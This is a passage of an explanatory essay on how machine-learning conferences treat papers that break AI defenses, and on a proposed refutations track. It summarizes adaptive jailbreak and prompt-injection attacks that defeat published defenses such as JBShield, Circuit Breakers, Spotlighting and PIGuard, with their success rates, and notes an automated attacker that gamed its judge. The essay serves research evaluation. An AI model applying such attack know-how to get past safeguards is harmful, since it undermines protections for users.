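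The paper may also have gone through another round of review. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), a preprint revised in July 2026, cites an OpenReview entry for the paper (7B9mTg7z25) and lists the submission as pending. The venue is unclear, and no reviews or decision have been found. The submission may have been rejected, withdrawn or abandoned, and the citation may have been out of date, so the entry isn't evidence of a hostile reception.

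A reviewer could reasonably have objected that the paper by Nasr and colleagues was not novel enough. In early 2025, Zhan and colleagues had released adaptive attacks on eight published defenses against prompt injection, and according to Munirathinam's summary, the attacks bypassed all eight with success rates above 50%. Munirathinam describes the later paper as extending that result to jailbreak defenses, but only two of its twelve defenses are against jailbreaks, and much of it covers the same problem as the earlier paper. Its higher success rates, human competition and range of methods are new, but the basic finding had been available for seven months.

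Zhan and colleagues' paper appeared in the Findings of NAACL 2025, a companion volume for papers that reviewers considered sound but the organisers didn't select for the main conference. Many good papers end up in Findings for various reasons. In this case, a reviewer or organiser may have found the result less exciting than those in the main programme.

### Other breaks and where they appeared

An earlier paper, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024), reported using a simple method to jailbreak many of the leading open and commercial models of the time. Croce and Andriushchenko had also worked on RobustBench, the ranking of image defenses. The paper first appeared online in April 2024, and then as a poster at an ICML 2024 workshop on AI safety, with a success rate of "nearly 100%". By the time ICLR accepted it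 for 2025, Andriushchenko and colleagues were reporting 100% on every model named in the abstract, as judged by GPT-4.

Most of those models had no defense beyond their developers' safety training. The exception was R2D2, which its creators had trained specifically to withstand GCG. Andriushchenko and colleagues emphasised that models have different weaknesses, so an attacker has to adapt to each one. They had also used a related search to win a competition on finding hidden triggers in sabotaged models. The paper therefore had a general lesson and a method that worked on a second problem, much like the image attack papers that conferences had accepted.

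Schwinn and Geisler broke one defense, Circuit Breakers. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate on both released models with only three changes to an attack from the defense's own evaluation. It is unclear whether they submitted the result to a conference.

One attack on Circuit Breakers changed the numbers that represent words inside the model, so it required access to the model's internals. Nasr and colleagues later broke the defense with ordinary text, which anyone could type. A company that offers its model only through a chat window could have dismissed the first attack as irrelevant to its product, but not the second.

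Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield, which looks for jailbreaks in a model's internal activations. It measures one signal of harmful content and another of jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its creators had reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, even against a version of GCG modified to interfere with the two signals. Derya and Sunar modified GCG differently, and their attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations and 53.4% in the best one. Against a second version of JBShield, which tries to correct the model's behaviour as well as detect the attack, they succeeded up to 30.7% of the time.

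JBShield's creators had tested their defense with an adaptive attack, as the 2020 paper recommended, but they aimed the attack badly, as many of the teams in that paper had. Recalibrating the detector with different numbers of examples didn't stop the new attack. Derya and Sunar blame the design, because a detector that needs both signals fails when either is missing.

They devote much of the same paper to a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, which checks a refusal signal at several layers and word positions instead of one. It separated their attack on JBShield from normal prompts with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That attack was designed to fool a different detector, so they also attacked the new defense with full knowledge of how it works. This attack succeeded at most 7% of the time and required 13 times as much computation.

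A paper that pairs a break with a new defense gives reviewers tired of broken defenses something else to reward, but it also gives readers another defense that only its creators have tested. Derya and Sunar tested theirs more carefully than most, and they cite earlier attacks on similar detectors as a reason for caution. Still, the 7% is only the best result from their own attacks, and a stronger attacker may do better. Their May 2026 manuscript still has a placeholder for the conference name, and they promise the code "after the reviews", so its reception is not yet known.

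### The case against another jailbreak paper

Javier Rando's "Do Not Write That Jailbreak Paper" (2025) argues for a higher bar. Jailbreaks are plentiful, so another one teaches readers little.

The results of Andriushchenko and colleagues support him. After they jailbroke more than a dozen models with simple methods, an informed reader should have expected that the next model could be jailbroken too. A paper confirming that expectation may be correct, but it is close to the "well-known results" that ICML lists as a possible reason for its lowest recommendation.

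Individual jailbreaks go out of date quickly. AgentDojo's fixed injection template still worked about a third of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, but never on GPT-5 Mini. A jailbreak of a commercial model may stop working before the conference takes place, while an attack paper on an image defense from 2018 still accurately describes that defense.

Publishing a working jailbreak also carries a risk, because criminals might use it. They would have little use for a pattern of pixels that makes a classifier confuse a cat with a dog. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their automated attack could be misused, but argue that keeping it secret would be more dangerous because people would go on deploying defenses that only appear to work. This argument is stronger for an attack that breaks a defense people rely on than for a new way to get forbidden answers from a model already known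 to give them.

### What refuting a defense adds

When a defense is published with a reported attack success rate of 2%, readers have reason to believe that figure, use the defense in a product and build on it in their research. If a new attack then succeeds 96% of the time, they have reason to stop. A jailbreak of a model with no added defense usually doesn't contradict a claim of this kind, because a developer who says they trained a model to refuse harmful requests hasn't promised that it always will.

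A refutation also reveals a fault in the original test, and other teams may be making the same mistake. For example, Munirathinam, an independent researcher, built a prompt-injection detector that compares suspicious text with known attacks, and it caught 19 of 20 test attacks. After reading Nasr and colleagues, he tried an adaptive attack, and the detector caught none of the attempts. He reported the failure in his own paper, which few defense authors do.

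In another test, an adaptive attack cut the detection rate of a second detector of his from 100% to zero, while his full set of detectors still caught all 20 of the same inputs. He takes this as partial support for combining defenses. But he had designed those inputs to fool one detector, so the test is weak evidence about an attacker who targets the whole set. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters.

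The line between jailbreaking a model and refuting a defense isn't always clear, however. Safety training is meant to make a model resist hostile inputs, so by a broad definition every jailbreak of a commercial model breaks a defense. The two overlap in R2D2, a model trained against one particular attack. The distinction depends on how specific the developer's claim was. If a developer publishes a success rate under a stated threat model, others can test whether it holds.

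Refutations of jailbreak defenses can become repetitive, as they can for image defenses. After Zhan and colleagues' eight defenses and the twelve in the later paper, nobody should be surprised by a break of another filter that had been tested only on a fixed list of attacks, and Rando's objection applies to such a break almost unchanged. JBShield is more interesting than most of the twelve because its creators had tried an adaptive attack, although the paper about it covers only one defense.

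### Why robustness is harder to measure in text

Attacks on language models have no agreed equivalent of the perturbation budget used for images, which lets two teams compare their results and lets a reviewer check that an attack stayed within the rules. An attacker can write a completely new paragraph, and there is no standard distance for deciding whether that paragraph is permitted.

Researchers can limit the number of attempts, the computing time or what the attacker sees, but they disagree about which limits are fair. The choice can decide the result. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

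$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, 0.4% of the human submissions succeeded. At that rate, 500 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one success, and the chance could be higher in practice because people learn from their failures. Two papers could therefore truthfully describe the same result as a 0.4% success rate or as a defense that will probably fail.

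In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking language model sees the defender's earlier responses and changes its approach each round. When only the attacker's first try counts, the success rate is between 0% and 1%, so a defense would look almost perfect in a paper that tested it only this way.

Nasr and colleagues argue against assuming that attackers have little computing power. They say a few days on rented hardware isn't a serious obstacle, whereas current technology can't break good encryption. Their standard makes sense for a defense that claims to stop determined attackers, but it is less fair to one meant to stop casual misuse, where making an attack a hundred times more expensive could be a real benefit.

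It is also hard to decide whether an attack succeeded. A program can check whether a classifier has labeled a cat as a dog, but whether an answer contains usable instructions for something harmful is a matter of judgement. Researchers usually leave that judgement to another language model or a classifier, which makes mistakes and which an automated attack may learn to exploit. While testing StruQ, Nasr and colleagues found that their automated attack had learned to get high scores in a way that showed nothing about the defense's robustness, so they checked all their reported successes by hand.

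Prompt injection is easier to score, because a program can check whether the model sent the email or deleted the file. But the automatic check sometimes failed during the competition, and human judges had to settle appeals. The paper also defined success differently for competitors and automated attacks. Competitors had to make the model complete both the attacker's task and the user's, while automated attacks only had to make it complete the attacker's.

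Results also depend on which model is being defended. An image defense usually comes with one network that others can download, but a filter or a protective prompt can be attached to any model. The search succeeded against Spotlighting 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47% on GPT-5 Mini. The models also keep changing, and when a company updates or withdraws one, nobody can repeat the original experiment. Attacks can be hard to repeat too. The reinforcement-learning attacks on the twelve defenses used a closed model without safety training, which outside researchers can't simply download.

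Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, write that jailbreak research has no equivalent of AutoAttack, the standard test for image defenses. They say a reliable equivalent would have to work without access to the model's internals, apply to any arrangement of defenses and run efficiently, and that no earlier method did all three. They propose an attack that they say meets these requirements, and report that it considerably outperformed existing attacks, even on a model that combined circuit-breaker training with a separate detector. But they trained their attacker to satisfy an automated judge of harm, so its results are only as reliable as that judge.

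Researchers could also design defenses to beat a standard attack specifically. Nasr and colleagues warn against doing this with their automated attacks, just as Yu and colleagues had complained that image defenses were exploiting AutoAttack.

### What reviewers can ask of a defense paper

Most reviewers can't run a competition or a large search, and it would be unreasonable to require a $20,000 contest for every new filter. But some checks need only the paper. The easiest is to ask for results from the same attack on the same model without the defense. If the attack already fails on the unprotected model, as AgentDojo's template did on GPT-5 Mini, its failure on the protected one is not evidence that the defense works. This is the closest equivalent to the unlimited-budget check for image classifiers.

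A reviewer can also ask how the success rate rises with the number of attempts, since a single figure doesn't distinguish a defense that blocks an attack from one that delays it. The median successful search took 13 queries against the unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Those numbers are a better measure of each defense's value than the fact that all of them failed. The paper should also report how often the defense interferes with legitimate work, because otherwise a filter that blocks nearly everything will look excellent.

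When a paper uses an automated judge to measure success, someone should read a sample of the outputs and report how often the judge was wrong. Authors should also show that they adapted their attack to their own defense and describe what they tried, because running GCG with its default settings is not an adaptive test.

Nasr and colleagues suggest two easier substitutes for a competition. Authors can spend some time trying to break their defense by hand, since they know its weak points best, and they can publish the code with a simple interface so that others can try. A reviewer can reasonably require both. Publishing the code also makes a later refutation easier to produce, which matters if the people able to write one can't count on a conference to accept it.

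Reviewers have to be open to modest claims, though. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. A paper could be correct and worth publishing if it claimed only this, measured the loss of usefulness and stated that a determined attacker would get through.

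## The proposal for a refutations and critiques track

Reviewers have to judge attack papers by criteria written mainly for new methods. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed separate criteria for such papers in *Position*, published in the NeurIPS 2025 track for position papers. They want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track for peer-reviewed challenges to earlier research. The proposal covers all of machine learning, and its examples of work that corrects a misleading conclusion include the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients.

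### Why errors stay in the record

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the large conferences have no robust way to correct accepted papers. A journal can print a correction or force a retraction, but conferences have no editorial board with that power and no way to attach a correction. Fixing an error is therefore up to the authors, who rarely withdraw a paper even when they admit the mistake.

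In *limits of reviewing papers*, Reiter (2023) made a similar complaint about conferences on language processing. Software companies expect users to find bugs after a release and have formal ways to report and patch them. Good medical journals do something similar for papers, but Reiter knew of no venue in his field that did.

Schaeffer and colleagues think catching the errors before acceptance is impractical. Reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, while finding and proving a deep flaw usually takes longer. Submissions to NeurIPS grew about tenfold in less than a decade, to more than 27,000 in 2025, while the number of qualified reviewers grew much more slowly.

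As evidence that errors get through peer review, Schaeffer and colleagues list contested papers, some of them award winners. In 2022, ICML gave an outstanding paper award to a method for training private models on condensed data. Carlini and two colleagues replied that the method was no more private than a naive baseline, and that the proof assumed something stronger than the result it was meant to prove. The list also includes an OpenAI paper on training language models from human feedback. Later papers treated one of its formulas as an exact equality, but it was only a loose upper bound, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked the results that relied on it.

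At least one of the paper's authors was among the critics in three of the five disputes it describes at greatest length. They know these cases well but aren't neutral judges of who was right. They also acknowledge that parts of the paper rest on anecdotes and personal experience, because little peer-reviewed evidence exists.

The list shows that reviewers accept flawed papers. It is weaker evidence that they reject refutations, since at least one refutation on it appeared at NeurIPS. Schaeffer and colleagues have only a few anecdotes to support that second claim. One researcher found that the team behind a new optimiser had compared it with a badly tuned rival, but described this only on Twitter because other researchers wouldn't value a paper about it. Another sent a critique to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that explicitly invites reproducibility studies,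 and still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers.

They also point out that *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, a critique in the online journal Distill, has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. But a comment on a famous paper would probably get far fewer citations than the paper itself, wherever the comment was published.

### How the track would work

The track would let researchers challenge other people's papers or their own. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the name "Refutations and Critiques" over "Reproducibility" because a reproducible result can still support the wrong conclusion. This is usually true of a broken defense, since rerunning the original weak attack reproduces the original score.

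The track would also accept critiques of papers whose claims are too vague to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, a method its creators called private without defining privacy. An attack has to break some definition of privacy, so InstaHide was as hard to refute as a defense with no threat model.

Reviewers would apply four criteria:

- **Rigour:** they can check the evidence independently.
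- **Substance:** the critique concerns a central claim, method or assumption.
- **Constructiveness:** the critique helps to correct the record and keeps to the research, not the people who did it.
- **Significance:** the criticised work is influential, and the critique changes the field's understanding.

The listed criteria do not include novel technique, so a reviewer could not reject an attack paper just for using PGD and BPDA. But reviewers could still raise much of the novelty objection under the significance criterion, since a routine break changes the field's understanding very little.

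The rule on substance may also be too strict. Reviewers would reject any submission that only disputes who deserves credit, and one of the paper's own examples is close to such a dispute. Francesco Orabona, a co-author of the paper, had argued that the core contribution of an award-winning ICML paper was already eight years old.

Schaeffer and colleagues leave most details of how the track would run undecided. It would fit into a conference's existing timetable and review process, probably after a pilot, but they don't say who would choose the reviewers or make the final decision. They think double-blind review may be unrealistic, because a critic's evidence can include public exchanges with the original authors. Reviewers might check that those authors knew of the objections and had a chance to respond. The original authors would probably also take part in the review "in a unique capacity",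 which could mean anything from writing a reply to having a say in the decision.

The conference would link an accepted critique to the original paper, as a journal does with an erratum. NeurIPS could do this fairly easily for its own papers, but would need another conference's cooperation to link critiques to papers published there. Sabre and AI-Guardian, for example, both appeared at IEEE S&P, which isn't one of the three conferences the proposal names.

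### A sample refutation

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) is an example of a submission. It criticises a paper about min-p, a method for choosing each next word from the probabilities that a language model computes. ICLR 2025 selected the min-p paper, its 18th highest-scoring submission, for an oral presentation.

Schaeffer (2025) describes the dispute in a blog post with the same title. The min-p team had reported that human raters consistently scored min-p's text above text from an older method, top-p. In the team's public data, the critics found scores for a third method that the paper had left out. They ran twelve tests, comparing min-p with both alternatives on quality and diversity at three settings. Min-p was significantly better in two at the 0.01 level. Running twelve tests raises the chance of a false positive, so the critics also divided the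 level by twelve, to about 0.0008, and no difference remained significant.

The team had also written that more than 54,000 code repositories used min-p, and both a reviewer and the area chair cited this as evidence of impact. The first author had found the number by searching GitHub for "min-p", which also turns up unrelated text, and the team later withdrew the figure.

The critics showed the team their findings before publishing, and the exchange improved both papers. The team told the critics that they had probably used the wrong prompt format for some models in a mathematics test, a format the critics had copied from the team's code. When the critics reran the test, most results stayed the same, but min-p did better on two models. This supports letting the criticised authors respond before anyone decides on a critique.

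The min-p team also ran a new study with human raters and changed the final version of their paper after the reviewers had finished. Schaeffer objects that nobody had reviewed the new material and that the team's public comment about the changes was incomplete. This is Schaeffer's account, and the team may have regarded the changes as ordinary corrections. But if authors can rewrite a paper after someone criticises it, a reader may no longer find in it the claims that the critique refutes.

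### Objections to a separate track

A track for criticism could attract petty or hostile papers, or coordinated campaigns against well-known researchers. Schaeffer and colleagues rely mainly on their four criteria to prevent this, along with a right of reply. They also argue that the present situation is worse, because disputes move to social media, where a critic's following can matter more than the evidence. A track would give readers a reviewed version of the dispute, though people would still argue online.

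A refutation can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues write that Zhang and others, who attacked a multi-resolution image defense, later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Zhang's team included Carlini, Croce, Hein and Tramèr, who have broken dozens of defenses between them, so experience doesn't prevent such mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues would require rigorous review of refutations, possibly with several rounds of discussion between critics and reviewers.

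The proposal deals less well with conflicts of interest. Schaeffer and colleagues complain that reviewers of a critique sometimes have ties to the criticised work, yet they would involve its authors in the process. Those authors know the work best but also have the most to lose. Letting them publish a reply without giving them a vote would be a reasonable compromise. Critics also have interests, especially if they are promoting a rival method, and the four criteria don't cover this.

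Reviewers would also be hard to find. Schaeffer and colleagues say that conferences already have too few qualified ones, and checking a refutation takes someone who understands both papers. New tracks are a lot of work even before review starts. Engelhardt and Gorman (2025) reported in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* that their track received 657 submissions in its first year. The organisers screened every paper by hand and rejected 140 without review, after checking each of those a second time.

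Schaeffer and colleagues' partial answer is that critics can spend much longer on a paper than reviewers can, so a refutation should arrive with most of the investigation done. Public comment forums aren't an easy alternative because someone has to moderate them, a task Reiter calls "unthinkable" for a large language-processing conference.

A more basic objection is that main tracks already accept good refutations. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge an award-winning 2021 paper that found many supposed advances in reinforcement learning were not improvements, and ICML's 2018 award to a refutation is another example. They reply that refutations are still harder to get through review, often because reviewers don't care about the paper being refuted. Without data on rejected critiques, neither side can show how much harder it is.

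A separate track might even make things worse, because main-track reviewers could start redirecting attack papers to it, and employers might give those papers less weight. Schaeffer and colleagues point to the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021, when the conference had few such papers and its usual criteria didn't suit them. Papers from that track now appear in the proceedings with the rest. This is an encouraging precedent, but unlike a dataset, which other researchers can use, a refutation mostly shows them what to stop using.

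### Trying the design on Sabre

Papers that attack image defenses would suit the track better than most critiques, because a short program can check whether the altered images stay within the budget and fool the defended model. The min-p dispute, by contrast, depends on human ratings and on what counts as a fair comparison.

Running the code would not have ended the dispute over Sabre, because its authors released new code after each break. If the track judged an attack against the newest version of a defense, the authors could keep the case open indefinitely by revising the defense. Schaeffer and colleagues don't address this problem. The track could instead judge the attack against the published paper and the code available when the critic submits. The authors could describe a repaired version in their reply, but it would count as a new claim, and the original claim would stay refuted.

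This rule would need an exception for incomplete code. If the released code lacks a component that the paper describes, an attack on that code is weak evidence about the defense. But if the paper doesn't mention the component either, readers couldn't have known they needed it, and the published claim is wrong.

The significance criterion would be a bigger obstacle. Carlini's first two breaks appeared before the conference, when hardly anyone could have built on Sabre, so a reviewer would have had to judge the defense not very influential. Yet an early break saves other researchers the most time, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves regret that critics often speak up only after the damage is done. The track should therefore also consider how much influence a paper is likely to have.

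NeurIPS 2026 scheduled its decisions about four and a half months after its submission deadline, so critics would still have to post urgent breaks online and use the track to get them checked later.

### Journals, replication and negative results

TMLR already offers some of what the track would. It asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, and it does not require novelty. A correct attack on one defense should meet those criteria, though reviewers may still find it uninteresting. Some TMLR papers are also presented at a large conference. ICLR set aside up to 150 presentation slots for journal papers in 2026.

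The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) began at ICLR in 2018 as an invitation to reproduce published papers. NeurIPS made it an official track for 2026. In NeurIPS's announcement, *MLRC 2026*, the organisers admit that the field's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward reproducibility studies. They write that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation.

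NeurIPS's rules are narrower than those Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. According to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, TMLR must accept a paper first, and the organisers then check only that it suits the track. Papers must examine work published at top machine-learning venues since 2025, which excludes Sabre and the thirteen defenses broken in 2020. Reproducibility must also be the central focus. An attack paper might qualify if it is written as a test of whether a claim holds more generally.

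In *Position* (ICML 2024), Karl, Kemeter and colleagues argue more broadly for publishing negative results. They distinguish new methods that fail to beat existing ones from existing methods that work less well than expected. Attack papers report the second kind of result, which Karl and colleagues think is already better regarded and published more often. This is also an impression, but it suggests that refutations aren't the hardest negative results to publish.

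*The illusion of peer review*, a blog essay, proposes a more radical plan in which a team would have to reproduce a paper under review elsewhere before submitting its own. A team submitting to NeurIPS in May, for instance, would reproduce an ICML submission from earlier that year. If ICML rejected the original, the reproduction could still appear in a track such as the one Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. Commenters worried that replicators would lack the time and resources. Another problem for defenses is that a faithful replication repeats the original test, so it would catch invented or miscalculated numbers but not a weak attack. To show that the attack was weak, the replicator would need to design a new one, and few people submitting to a general conference have done that before.

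### What changed in 2026

NeurIPS included the proposal in a 2025 panel, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*, along with position papers on AI-generated surveys and on scientific consensus about AI policy. The panel's abstract contains no commitment to create the track.

NeurIPS's 2026 calls and guidelines don't include a track by that name, but they give an attack paper four possible routes:

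| Route at NeurIPS 2026 | What it rewards | Main difficulty for an attack paper | In the proceedings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main track, general | New insight, with or without a new method | Reviewers may find another break unsurprising | Yes |
| Main track, Negative Results | A surprising result that changes how people approach a question | High bar for originality and significance | Yes |
| Evaluations & Datasets | Better ways of testing systems, including audits of earlier tests | Has to matter for evaluation, not just for one defense | Yes |
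| Reproducibility (MLRC) | Careful tests of published claims | TMLR has to accept it first, and older targets don't count | No |

The Negative Results category helps authors because NeurIPS tells reviewers that a paper doesn't have to offer a fix, but reviewers should also expect deeper analysis than a report that an experiment failed. NeurIPS (2026) gives as examples a proof that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once and a study that overturned common beliefs about why neural networks generalise. By that standard, the 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients would have a good chance, while the two-page note on the CVPR defenses would have almost none. Authors can't switch categories after submission, so they have to judge in advance how surprised their reviewers will be.

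The NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets track, formerly Datasets and Benchmarks, is probably the best fit for attack papers. NeurIPS invites papers that reproduce, audit and stress-test earlier evaluations, and also mentions red-teaming, negative results and critical analyses. A defense's reported robustness is the result of an evaluation, so authors can fairly present an attack on the defense as an audit of that evaluation. They would still have to explain how their work improves evaluation, which is easier for a study of twelve defenses than for a break of one.

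ICLR and ICML have no known refutations track either, and ICML's 2026 main-track review form makes no special provision for refutations.

The proposal may have had little influence on the changes at NeurIPS. When the organisers announced the reproducibility track, they described it as the result of eight years of work on the challenge and didn't mention a refutations track. NeurIPS has adopted some of what Schaeffer and colleagues wanted, mainly official places for critical work. But in its 2026 calls, it doesn't promise to link a critique to the paper it criticises or to let that paper's authors reply formally.
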